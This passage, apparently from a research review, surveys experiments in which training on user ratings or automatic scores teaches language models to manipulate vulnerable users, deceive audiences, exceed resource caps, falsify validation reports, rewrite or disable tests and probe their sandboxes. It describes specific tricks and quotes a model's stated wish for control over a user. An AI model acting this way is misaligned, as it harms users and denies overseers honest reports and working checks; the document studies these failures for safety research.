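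A model can be selective in this way only if it has information about the person giving the rating. It usually has little about a paid rater, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. For a user, it may have a history, a writing style and a stored profile. Training on users' own feedback, as OpenAI did in part for its 2025 ChatGPT update, therefore gives a model more opportunity for targeted manipulation than training on anonymous ratings.

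### Tests that missed the harm, and fixes that hid it

Developers would normally expect standard safety tests to detect a model that recommends heroin. Williams and colleagues ran two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions shifts when the user suggests an answer. The second measures how much the model's feedback on a piece of work changes when the user claims to like, dislike or have written it. Higher scores are worse on all three tests.

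| Model | Sycophancy on quiz answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxic language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy-talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy-talk, 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy-talk, with safety examples added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2% of users looked no worse than the original on the tests, which is unsurprising because they contain none of the cues that trigger its harmful behaviour.

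The bottom row of the table is more worrying. Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by adding examples to the training data from a public collection of human judgements about safe and helpful answers. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy-talk. They did improve the test scores, so a developer who relied on those scores would think training had made the model safer.

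As a second remedy, the researchers used another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions, including one with written principles and one that turned the rejected conversations into negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case. In the booking-assistance task, filtering stopped the model from inventing reservations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a film festival pass but was a little worried about the subtitles. After the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first, without mentioning the error.

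The filter let much of this subtler steering through, even though its input included the error message and its instructions explained that the user couldn't see it. In therapy-talk and political-questions, it removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but training on the remaining borderline ones still made the model harmful. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained only on acceptable-looking conversations will behave acceptably.

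### When larger models resist, and when they don't

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, investigated which models learn to exploit users and under what conditions. They trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They adapted three of the earlier settings, which they call Therapy Talk, Action Advice and Political Question-Answer, and made half of the users in each gameable.

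The researchers trained the models with GRPO. Each model wrote five replies to each prompt, and a language model playing the user rated them. Each run used only 600 prompts, and the researchers repeated every run three times.

A separate AI judge then scored the harm in each reply from 1 to 10. In the two advice settings, a high score meant encouraging harmful behaviour. In the political setting, it meant uncritically adopting the user's views. From these scores, Eshuijs and colleagues calculated a harmful-exploitation gap:

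gap = average harm score with gameable users − average harm score with other users.

A model that scores 7 with gameable users and 2 with the others has a gap of 5. A model that scores 7 with everyone does more harm overall, but its gap is zero. The gap is therefore good for detecting selective exploitation but doesn't measure total harm. For each run, the researchers used the largest gap that the model reached during training.

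They then ranked the models by size and by gap and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of +1 would mean that every larger model had a larger gap, and −1 that every larger model had a smaller one. Larger models tended to be less exploitative in Therapy Talk (a correlation of −0.84) but more exploitative in Action Advice (+0.81) and Political Question-Answer (+0.72).

With only 11 models, a single model can strongly affect a correlation. The correlations for Therapy Talk and Action Advice remain strong whichever model is left out, but the political correlation can fall as low as 0.12. Size also doesn't determine what an individual model will do. In Therapy Talk, a 4-billion-parameter model's gap didn't grow during the first half of training, but it ended up larger than the gaps of two smaller models from the same family.

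To find out why the direction reversed, Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice step by step until it resembled Therapy Talk. First they told the model that it was a therapy chatbot, which alone removed the positive correlation between size and exploitation. Next they added notes describing the gameable users as vulnerable, which had a small and unreliable effect. Finally, they made the messages from both groups of users similar in style, so that the model could no longer recognize gameable users by how eagerly they sought approval. The results came close to those in Therapy Talk only after this last change.

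The proposed explanation is that larger models respond better to both instructions and a person's tone. A larger model is more cautious when told to act as a therapist for a vulnerable person. Without that instruction, it is better at noticing from someone's tone that they want encouragement, and at taking advantage of it. This explanation fits the experiment, but the step-by-step changes all started from Action Advice and do not explain the political result.

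A model could also earn a high rating by sounding attentive, without endorsing harmful behaviour such as drinking. In Therapy Talk, the harm score accounted for 5% of the variation in gameable users' ratings, compared with 29% in Action Advice and 65% in the political setting. Gameable users in the two advice settings also preferred replies that asked questions and avoided stock warnings. The percentages depend partly on which replies the models wrote, so they don't prove that the Therapy Talk reward was safer in itself.

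### Why a model's own replies can limit the harm

Training is "on-policy" when a model learns from replies it has just produced. If safety training has made harmful replies so rare that none appears among the five attempts, GRPO has nothing harmful to reinforce. Eshuijs and colleagues call this protection a safety buffer.

The experiments also included two models of about 7 billion parameters that had learned from text but had received no chat or safety training. During training in Therapy Talk, both developed large gaps, similar to those of the smallest chat models. Chat models with about 7 billion parameters showed little or no exploitation, so the protection seems to come from the earlier chat and safety training rather than from size alone.

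Williams and colleagues also used their model's own replies, but KTO took the 10 best of 160 conversations, each with a different opening situation, so one unusual harmful reply anywhere in the batch could become a training example. GRPO compares replies only with others to the same prompt. This difference may help explain why harmful behaviour appeared more reliably in the earlier work, though the two studies also used different models and different shares of gameable users.

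Eshuijs and colleagues also argue that training on replies from other sources would bypass the buffer. This is plausible, because such replies could include harmful ones that the model would never have written. But the team did not test this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The buffer is also hard to measure in advance. Three models that started with a gap of zero in Therapy Talk ended training with very different gaps, and the probability that each model initially gave to harmful replies didn't predict these differences. Most safety benchmarks didn't help either. An existing sycophancy test did predict exploitation in Action Advice, where models that agreed more readily with users developed larger gaps, but it wasn't reliable in the other two settings.

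### Winning over an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used the approval of a simulated audience to train two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles, with instructions to remain truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them.

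El and Zou used two training methods. The first trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. The second also trained it to predict the reasons audience members gave. Both methods make whatever wins approval more frequent, though neither is reinforcement learning in the usual sense. The table gives the percentage of messages that an AI judge classed as problematic before training and after training with the second method.

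| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Populist election rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Election disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

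Nine of the ten rates rose. The most striking figure in the study's summary, a 188.6% increase in social media disinformation, is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. Llama's disinformation rate fell by more than a quarter, even though its posts became more popular. The increases also vary in seriousness. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Populist rhetoric may be divisive without being deceptive.

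The evidence is mixed on whether the models gained success by becoming less honest, as the idea of a bargain implies. In sales, Qwen's trained version misrepresented products more often than the original but won only about 50.5% of contests against it.

El and Zou also showed Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is good evidence that training on a simulated audience can make a model more persuasive to humans. If the AI judge's count is right, only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented the product. Even if people had chosen every one of those pitches, that would have raised an even split by at most 1.3 percentage points. Most of the advantage must have come from something other than misrepresentation, such as better writing.

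Being persuasive is also different from seeking power. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) studies AI's ability to change people's political views, which a model can have regardless of how it uses it. In El and Zou's election task, a successful message would help a candidate gain office, which could increase the candidate's power but would not give the model control over anyone.

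### Simulated users and AI judges

The prompt determines what a simulated user wants. In one prompt that Eshuijs and colleagues used, the user would like to drink and is looking for a reason to justify it. The experimenters therefore built in the flaw that the model learned to exploit. This is a reasonable way to study the flaw's effects, but it is not evidence that 2% of real users, or any other share, have it. Williams and colleagues acknowledge other artificial features, such as a booking tool that always fails and harmful actions that consistently lead to better ratings.

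Language models can also differ widely in how they score a given user's satisfaction. Eshuijs and colleagues had a second, stronger model rescore 3,300 replies. The two models' harm scores were within one point of each other 82% of the time, but their scores for the simulated user's satisfaction were that close only 12% of the time. The researchers note that the prompt described the user's wishes in a single sentence and left many preferences open. Replacing the model that plays the user might therefore change what the trained model learns.

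The harm scores are better supported. Three of the researchers rated 150 replies without knowing which model had written them, and the AI judge's ratings matched theirs about as closely as theirs matched one another's. The judge's ratings tended to be more lenient in the two advice settings. This matters less for the harmful-exploitation gap, which is the difference between two averages, because a constant error cancels out.

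A judge's ratings can also depend on the information it has about the user. In some milder therapy-talk settings, such as overeating and overspending, Williams and colleagues' judge didn't count encouragement as harmful unless its input also showed that the user was gullible. They estimate that this capped the measured rate of harmful encouragement at about 90%, even if the model encouraged every gameable user.

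### From pleasing a user to seeking power

Some of this behaviour is plain sycophancy. The political model agrees with whatever the user believes, and a therapy model that encourages every user gives them the answer they hope for. Both can get high ratings without changing anything about the user.

Targeting is closer to manipulation, because the model uses what it knows about a person's weaknesses to decide whom to mislead. The two replies to Mateo are the clearest example, and the gaps that Eshuijs and colleagues measured show the same selectivity in several other models. El and Zou's models faced a mixed audience that chose by majority, so their results show general deception but not whether the models would target particular people.

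In action-advice, the user hasn't decided what to do, and the model gets better ratings later in the conversation if the user takes the harmful action. The model learned to get users to take it by hiding the risks. Influencing someone's conduct to get a higher score is a small and temporary form of social influence. It does not give the model access, authority or lasting influence over the person.

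Williams and colleagues use the term "feedback gaming" where Everitt and colleagues use "feedback tampering", because they think tampering suggests deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes to what a person values. Williams and colleagues' models mostly exploited preferences that the simulated users already had.

The closest thing to an expressed desire for power appeared when researchers gave a therapy model private space to plan its replies and told it to keep asking itself why it had its goals. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it planned to validate a man's beliefs about methamphetamine so that he would keep coming back to therapy. In another, it wrote that it wanted to keep "a sense of control and power" over the user's life.

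This is weak evidence of power-seeking. Such statements of harmful intent were rare, and the researchers describe the prompt that produced them as very extreme. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produces its answer. Each therapy-talk conversation had only one message and one reply, so the model was never rewarded when a user came back. The training could have taught it to say what a dependent user likes to hear, but could not have directly rewarded it for making the user more dependent.

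None of these experiments shows a model trying to gain lasting influence, and they gave models little reason to try. Booking-assistance and action-advice conversations lasted only two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as 10 turns and saw no significant increase in harm, but the training was unstable. They attribute this to their method and expect manipulation to become more effective as training over long conversations improves.

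A better test would be to train a model over many sessions with the same users, some of whom it could make dependent on its advice. Researchers could then tell the model that a user's next session would be with a different chatbot, and see whether it still accepted a lower rating now to keep that user dependent.

The experiments also leave half of the specialization claim untested, because they don't include a copy of the same model trained on automatically graded technical work. Apart from using the booking tool, the models could only send text, so the results can't show whether a model that learned to lie about a failed booking would also delete a failed software test.

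## Experiments that reward automatically graded technical work

Training on automatic scores can teach a language model to exceed explicit resource limits in its instructions or to falsify the evidence that a grader reads. Researchers have shown this mainly with small models, on tasks built for the purpose. In developers' real training environments, auditors have mostly found milder flaws, such as leaked answers and tests that pass bad code.

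Developers were the first to see models tamper with their graders. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a reasoning model that learned to game its tests while training on coding tasks. The model ended the program before all the tests had run, which the environment recorded as a success, or made the test software skip its checks. Both tricks interfere with the grader, but neither gives the model computing power or access that it could use for anything else.

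### Tasks in which a violation pays

Shen trains directly on resource use. Each task contains a reward-context conflict, in which the best forbidden course of action earns more than the best permitted one. Shen checks this by running two reference solutions through the same tools the agent will use. The first completes the task within the rules. The second breaks a rule and scores higher than the best permitted solution or, where that solution is hard to find, higher than a calculated upper limit on permitted scores.

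An attempt that breaks a rule is a profitable violation if it earns more than any permitted attempt could. The count of all violations is higher because it also includes clumsy attempts that break a rule and gain nothing.

The starting model was Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, and the training algorithm was GRPO. The instructions stated the limits during both training and testing. One copy of the model trained on the task score alone. Another trained on

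score − λ × (1 if the attempt broke any rule, otherwise 0).

The penalty lowers every forbidden score by λ and leaves the permitted scores alone. The best permitted attempt therefore comes out ahead when

λ > best forbidden score − best permitted score.

If the best permitted attempt scores 0.7 and the best forbidden one scores 0.9, the penalty must exceed 0.2 for the permitted attempt to score higher. Shen set the penalty, λ, to 1, which would lower the forbidden score in this example to −0.1.

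This condition assumes that the trainer detects every violation, which is easy in a simulation that records each action. If a monitor in a real company caught only 15% of violations, a penalty of 1 would lower the average forbidden score from 0.9 to 0.75, and breaking the rule would still earn more reward than following it. The condition also describes only the best possible behaviour under each reward, which training may not find.

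### More work from forbidden requests

In the API task, an agent has a list of jobs to finish before a deadline. It can do them with local computation or send requests to an outside service, but its instructions cap the total number of requests across all accounts. Extra requests let it finish more jobs, and the score measures the work it actually completes.

The test used 24 cases, each with a low-cap and a high-cap version, and each model tried every version twice. The jobs and scoring were the same in both versions, so a large number of requests could violate the low cap but be acceptable under the high one. The measure of completed work ranges from 0 to 1.

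| Result on the API task | Before training | Trained on score alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable violations, low cap | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| All violations, low cap | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Completed work, low cap | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Completed work, high cap | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

The model trained on score alone got better at its work. It completed almost all of it when the cap was high, and more than before when the cap was low, partly by exceeding the cap. A developer who checked only the quality and amount of its work would see steady progress.

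The penalty eliminated the violations that raised the model's reward, but under the low cap the model completed little more work than before training. It still used extra requests when allowed, so it had not simply become reluctant to make them. In one pair of cases, it made 9 requests under the low cap and 17 under the high one, and its completed work rose from 0.708 to 1.

On nine cases, the original model broke no rules in four attempts at each. After training on score alone, it committed profitable violations in 32 of 36 attempts at the same cases. Four attempts per case are too few to rule out occasional violations before training, but training clearly made violations the usual behaviour on cases where they had been rare or absent.

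This is a mild case of technical resource acquisition, of the same kind as taking a third processor. The agent kept no access after the task ended and did nothing comparable to breaking into another company's systems, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

As with the person timing the processor job by stopwatch, a human grader who counted finished jobs would have created the same incentive.

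### Better reports of worse repairs

In the validation task, an agent must repair a piece of work and publish a report showing that the current version passes its checks. The score depends on the report. The rules forbid changing the checks or publishing an outdated passing report, but the tools let the agent do both.

In this experiment, training on score alone made the work worse. The model raised its score by breaking the rules in 1 of 48 attempts before training and in all 48 afterward. Its reported scores approached the maximum while it completed much less of the real repair work. On a scale from 0 to 1, completed repairs fell from 0.926 to 0.208 even under looser rules, and the trained model reached 0.072 under the strict rules.

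This is tampering because the agent fed the grader false or outdated evidence. The agent had no access to the scoring program itself, and it gained a higher score but no extra resources.

The penalty stopped the violations in all 48 attempts under the strict rules, and completed repairs reached 0.808. Under the looser rules they reached 0.813, still below the original model's 0.926. On the API task, the penalty had improved both compliance and the amount of work done, but here it prevented the cheating without making the model better at repairs than it was before training.

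The model learned different misconduct in the API and validation tasks, even though both used the same starting model, the same algorithm and automatic scoring. Extra resources raised the score in the API task, while false evidence raised it in the validation task. This agrees with the theoretical argument that what a model learns to take or alter depends on the task and the actions it allows, as well as on the type of grader.

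### Learning and unlearning a violation

Shen tested whether a few badly designed tasks have much effect when mixed with many good ones. One copy of the model trained on a mixture in which 25% of the tasks were conflict tasks. The rest were ordinary tasks, which gave the model enough permission to do the same jobs fully. Another copy trained only on conflict tasks. Both copies saw the same 64 underlying cases and received the same amount of training.

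On the API task, the 25% copy committed profitable violations in 18.8% of attempts, compared with 81.3% for the other copy. The difference was smaller on Allocation, a second resource task where an agent divides a limited budget over several periods (25.0% compared with 37.5%). Both copies did about equally well when they had full permission, so the conflict-free tasks did not reduce the model's skill.

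The diluted mixture lost its advantage with more training. After 128 updates, a 25% mixture reached 97.9% on the API task and 83.3% on Allocation. A run with only conflict tasks ended at 95.8% and 68.8%, though the two runs had different lengths.

The number of conflicts a model encounters in training may matter more than their share of the cases. In the matched comparison, the 25% copy had about 16 cases with a conflict and the other copy had 64. The 128-update run used 256 cases, so about 64 of them would have contained a conflict, and by then violations were almost universal. This rough comparison between single training runs suggests that lowering the share of conflicts delays violations more than it prevents them.

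Every task in the mixture experiment concerned resources, and the ordinary ones rewarded heavy use of them. The experiment did not vary the balance between conversation and technical work, so replacing conflict tasks with conversations might have a different effect. The comparison does show that two technical training sets of the same size can produce very different amounts of misconduct, at least for a while, depending on how many of their tasks reward it.

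Adding the penalty late worked much less well than starting with it. Shen took a model that had learned to violate limits and continued training one copy on score alone and another with the penalty. On the API task, the copy trained on score alone then broke a rule in 44 of 48 attempts (92%), and the copy trained with the penalty did so in 34 (71%). A model trained with the penalty from the beginning broke a rule in 8.3% of attempts. The runs and test cases differed, so the exact gap means little, but a developer who discovers the problem late evidently can't count on a penalty to remove it quickly.

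### From reports to resources and back

Both the violations and the restraint carried over to some extent between resource tasks and reporting tasks. Shen trained models only on the validation task and tested them on new Allocation cases. To test the reverse, Shen gave models trained on the two resource tasks a finished product to release. After a report had passed, the owner changed the rule it was meant to satisfy, and the agent had to produce a new report before publishing.

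| Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Before training | Score alone | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Resources | Profitable violations | 32.3% | 45.2% | 27.4% |
| Resources | Reports | Task finished without any violation | 67.2% | 53.1% | 89.1% |

All three models in the bottom row finished the real work every time. They differed only in whether they followed the procedure, so a test of the finished product would have shown no difference between them.

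Restraint learned from reports carried over only modestly to resources. The penalty-trained model broke at least one rule in 39 of 62 attempts, as often as the original model, while the model trained on score alone did so in 46. The penalty seems mainly to have stopped a bad habit from spreading, without making the model more careful about budgets than it was before training. Restraint learned from resources carried over better to reports. But in a harder version of the release task, which also withdrew and restored the agent's permission to use an outside vendor, the penalty-trained model finished without a violation in only 56.3% of attempts, compared with 45.3% for the model trained on score alone.

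When trained on score alone, a model that had practised only false reporting overspent more often, and one that had practised only exceeding resource limits became more careless about evidence. The samples are small, but they count against the idea that tampering and technical resource acquisition stay separate. They don't show whether either habit would affect a model's behaviour in conversation.

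Some apparent transfer is harder to interpret. On 25 tasks chosen as illustrations from an outside set of games, a model trained only on the validation task triggered automatic cheating flags in 68% of attempts, up from 32% before training. In a word-guessing game where the answer was "smash", the model submitted "SMA" in brackets and then wrote that it was confident in "small". The game's software completed "SMA" to "smash" and gave full marks. The model may have exploited this flaw by accident, since it then named the wrong word.

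These experiments use one model of 4 billion parameters, and each comparison uses only one trained copy per kind of reward, so another training run might give different figures. Shen conjectures that more capable models could learn subtler violations, but has not tested the effect of model size. The tasks were also selected because they rewarded violations, so the experiments show what a model can learn from such tasks, but not how often developers train on them.

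### When honest work rarely scores

An ordinary test suite often doesn't meet the strict definition of a conflict. If it gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, an honest solution and a trick that passes the tests both earn the maximum score. A model can still learn the trick if it seldom produces an honest solution.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem. It tries honestly in eight of them and passes once. In the other eight, it rewrites the tests and passes seven times. The average score is 0.5, so each pass counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5 before any rescaling. The honest attempts add up to −3 and the attempts that rewrote the tests add up to +3, even though passing by rewriting the tests scored no higher than passing honestly.

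Wu and Tang (2026) observed this in *From Rebound to Remedy*. They trained two models, with about 3 and 4 billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though the researchers never suggested it.

At first, both models tried to rewrite the tests and mostly failed, because they wrote new tests that their own code couldn't pass. After about 10 training steps they switched to honest attempts, which also rarely succeeded. From about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with statements that only printed a message. This soon became their dominant behaviour. The same sequence occurred in all five repetitions with each model.

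Easier problems kept the 4-billion-parameter model from cheating, but the smaller model, which solved fewer of them, still returned to rewriting tests. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. The lower the limit, the sooner cheating took over, which supports their explanation that a shortage of reward from honest solutions drives it.

This is plain tampering, and the training directly reinforced it. But the researchers had given the models access to the tests, so the models didn't have to gain it themselves. Wu and Tang point out that the simplest remedy is usually to restrict permissions.

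### How leaky real environments are

Estimates of how many coding tasks accept a wrong answer vary widely with the method. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs in which tests decide whether a fix works. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write wrong patches that would pass the tests. The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported that 28.6% of the tasks accepted a wrong patch.

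A later check lowered this rate to 22.4%, because on three of the tasks the only passing patches contained the correct fix. A stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then found wrong patches that passed for 28 of the 49 tasks in a single run, but it had seen part of the correct solution, which a model in training would not. Without that help, the rate was 32.0%. Counting only patches that fail on inputs mentioned in the bug report lowers the original audit's rate to 8.2%.

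Besides attacking a test suite to see what it would accept, researchers can check records of real attempts to see what it has rewarded. Rajan found that at least 324 of 5,016 rewarded attempts (6.5%) in SWE-smith, a public training set, were wrong fixes. In a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, the figure was 9 of 384 (2.3%). Language models judged the fixes, and the counts include only confirmed cases, so the true rates could be higher.

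Most of the nine wrong fixes in the NVIDIA sample repaired the bug only partly or broke something else. On two tasks, the tests checked only unrelated work, so a patch that ignored the bug could pass. None of this is tampering or resource acquisition, and much of it may be honest error. Rewarding such fixes could still teach a model to stop as soon as a repair looks complete, which would encourage apparent-success-seeking.

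A more obvious loophole can dominate what a model learns. In *The Weakest Link* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters saw the tests in its prompt and learned during training to copy them into its code. Its pass rate rose to 92.0%, but that figure is almost useless as a measure of its ability to program. This is reward hacking without tampering, since the model left the tests intact.

Other graders pass otherwise correct work that includes harmful extra actions. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examines tasks in which agents operate simulated apps and office software. In one task, the agent must request money from each colleague who hasn't paid for a shared dinner. The tests still pass if the agent sends one colleague the same request twice.

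The duplicate earns the same reward as the correct run, so the conflict seen in the API task does not arise here. Training would neither push a model toward the duplicate nor correct an accidental one. Abrich chose the errors after reading the graders' code and does not estimate how common such gaps are. Adding a check on the number of requests closed this gap.

The broadest record comes from a developer's own training run. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams across 147 environments, about a third of them in software and IT. During the run, they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. The total includes fixes for crashes, broken tasks and graders that rejected good work, so it is not a count of cheating. The table lists the main ways to get undeserved reward, and an environment can appear in more than one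 row.

| Flaw | Example | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Feedback on a failed attempt listed the hidden tests by name | 60 |
| Constant answers | Printing "error" for every input earned 75% of the best honest score | 16 |
| Delegation | A server supposedly written in the language Rust secretly ran one written in Python | 15 |
| Recoverable solutions | The correct code remained in the project's version history | 14 |
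| Lookup tables | A compiler stored the expected outputs of the public test programs | 2 |

In most of these cases, the agent finds an answer, or an easy substitute for one, that is useful only for that task. This is neither tampering nor resource acquisition. Delegation is a borderline case, because the agent relies on software that the rules don't allow. The agent could tamper with a few of the graders. For example, one test runner read the reward from a file that the agent could write to.

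When one flaw was fixed, agents often found another way to cheat. After the team removed the correct code from the version history of one set of tasks, agents in 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the project or its fix from the internet. Those sessions had an average score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. This kind of switch happens entirely within technical training, and a developer who checks only whether the old trick has stopped can miss it.

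In 25 environments, agents also probed the platform they were running on. They tried to stop or inspect the process that carried out their commands, and they moved system libraries. These probes ended the agent's own session, and Zarov and colleagues found no case in which an agent obtained credentials. Of the conduct in this training run, probing comes closest to an attempt to gain unauthorized control, but there is no evidence that agents learned it from reward. The team gives figures for one environment, where probing occurred in 23 of 146 sessions. That environment was a capture-the-flag exercise, a security contest in which looking for weaknesses is part of the task.

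## Experiments that separate the grader from the subject of the task

The experiments by Williams and colleagues and by Shen differ in both grader and subject, so comparing them can't show which difference led to which kind of misconduct. Two graders and two subjects make four combinations, and the usual comparison includes only two of them.

| Grader | Social subject | Technical subject |
|---|---|---|
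| People, or a model of their ratings | A user rates advice about her café | A reviewer spends ten minutes checking a software fix |
| A program | A program scores a negotiator by the final price | A test suite scores a software fix |

The explanations make different predictions for the other two cells. If the grader determines what a model learns, the negotiator should learn to tamper with the recorded price rather than to manipulate people, while the coding agent with a human reviewer should learn to influence the reviewer. If the subject matters more, the negotiator should learn to manipulate people and the coding agent to manipulate computer systems, regardless of who or what grades them.

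### Faulty programs that people approved

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on human-judged technical work. The experiment used two tasks to test whether ordinary training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch.

In the reading task, a model answered a question about a long story by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. A reward model scored these answers. One version of the reward model had learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and a more general version had learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. In the programming task, a different model wrote solutions to competition-style problems. Each problem came with about 34 tests, and a solution counted as correct only if it passed them all.

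The researchers then asked people to judge each model's answers from before and after training. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. For the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

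| Task and training reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, network trained on similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general network | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate than before. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance.

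The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read because they had more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. Evaluators therefore relied on running tests, and the programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator caught the mistake only in the original model's program. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, so they hadn't become careless.

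Nobody graded the programs by hand during training, so this experiment doesn't fill the missing cell of the table. Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they imitated one by giving a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest official tests and 0 to the rest. They based this rule on a pilot study in which evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The score had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between different evaluators (0.63).

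The programming model therefore learned to produce work that misled people, even though a program did all the grading. The two easy tests missed roughly the same flaws as a hurried reviewer, so code that exploited the tests also got past the reviewer.

Wen and colleagues also trained a model on the full set of tests. Its programs became more correct, and the rate at which people approved faulty ones rose much less. A program graded both versions on the same subject, so the difference must have come from how thoroughly the grader checked the work. A developer who replaces human reviewers with a weak test suite may therefore get the same misleading code.

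None of this is power-seeking, because the model gains no access or authority. The result also does not show that the model represented its reviewers at all, because writing code that handles only simple cases would have been enough to earn the reward.

### Missing pages in the reading task

Later work has cast doubt on the reading results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that it had cut the stories so short that, in roughly 86–88% of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward network received none of the story. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the network couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, the model could raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

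The critics repeated the reading experiment that used the general reward network. They restored the full stories, used a newer model (Llama 3.1), and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no reward hacking.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up test suggests another cause as well. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model didn't trade accuracy for reward as the original model had. The newer model or the added reasoning must therefore have made some difference. The researchers couldn't afford the runs needed to separate the two, and they didn't repeat the study with human evaluators.

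A longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, who argue that training software often cuts long texts short and that hiding the story from the reward network imitates a busy person who can't check every source. But the evaluators in this study could look at the story, so the reward network had less information than the people it was supposed to imitate, though many real raters do judge answers without reading the source.

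The programming result is less in doubt. The critics found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and had limited solutions to a length that might encourage dense, unreadable code. But they didn't retrain the programming model, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The result still depends on just 10 evaluators and one model.

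Chandna and colleagues argue that ratings from paid annotators and ratings from a model's own users are different kinds of feedback, and that evidence about one may not apply to the other. They don't dispute that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and one of them, Carroll, also co-authored the experiments on gameable users.

### Points for social manoeuvres

The main training evidence on social tasks scored by a program comes from MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of text adventure games. Pan (2026) describes the benchmark in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* as having 134 games with more than half a million scenes. In each scene, the agent reads a passage and picks an action from a list, such as pretending to help a rival to work against her later. The game awards points for achievements such as exposing a plot or getting married. No person rates the agent's choices,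 and the agent can change its score only by playing.

GPT-4 labelled the scenes for deception, manipulation, theft and other harms, and the agent never saw these labels. On a sample of 2,000 scenes, GPT-4's labels were usually as accurate as those of paid human annotators when judged against the researchers' own labels.

The benchmark also measures how much power the agent's character exercises. It counts the scenes in which the character has a physical, economic or social impact, or affects other people's wellbeing, and averages the counts over k playthroughs:

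power = (1/k) × sum over playthroughs of (physical + economic + social + wellbeing).

This is broader than power-seeking, because a character who lawfully spends her own money also exercises economic power. The measure doesn't record whether she had permission.

Pan compared an agent that chose at random with a small agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect points, and with GPT-4, which received instructions but no training on the games. Except in the last row, the table shows each result as a percentage of the random agent's total. The random agent earned 18.0% of the available points.

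| Measure | Trained on points | Trained, with harm penalty | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to be ethical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic power | 107 | 110 | 100 | 92 |
| Physical power | 108 | 104 | 99 | 99 |
| Social power | 109 | 107 | 85 | 81 |
| Power over others' wellbeing | 111 | 107 | 102 | 98 |
| Deception | 100 | 108 | 90 | 92 |
| Manipulation | 120 | 119 | 91 | 87 |
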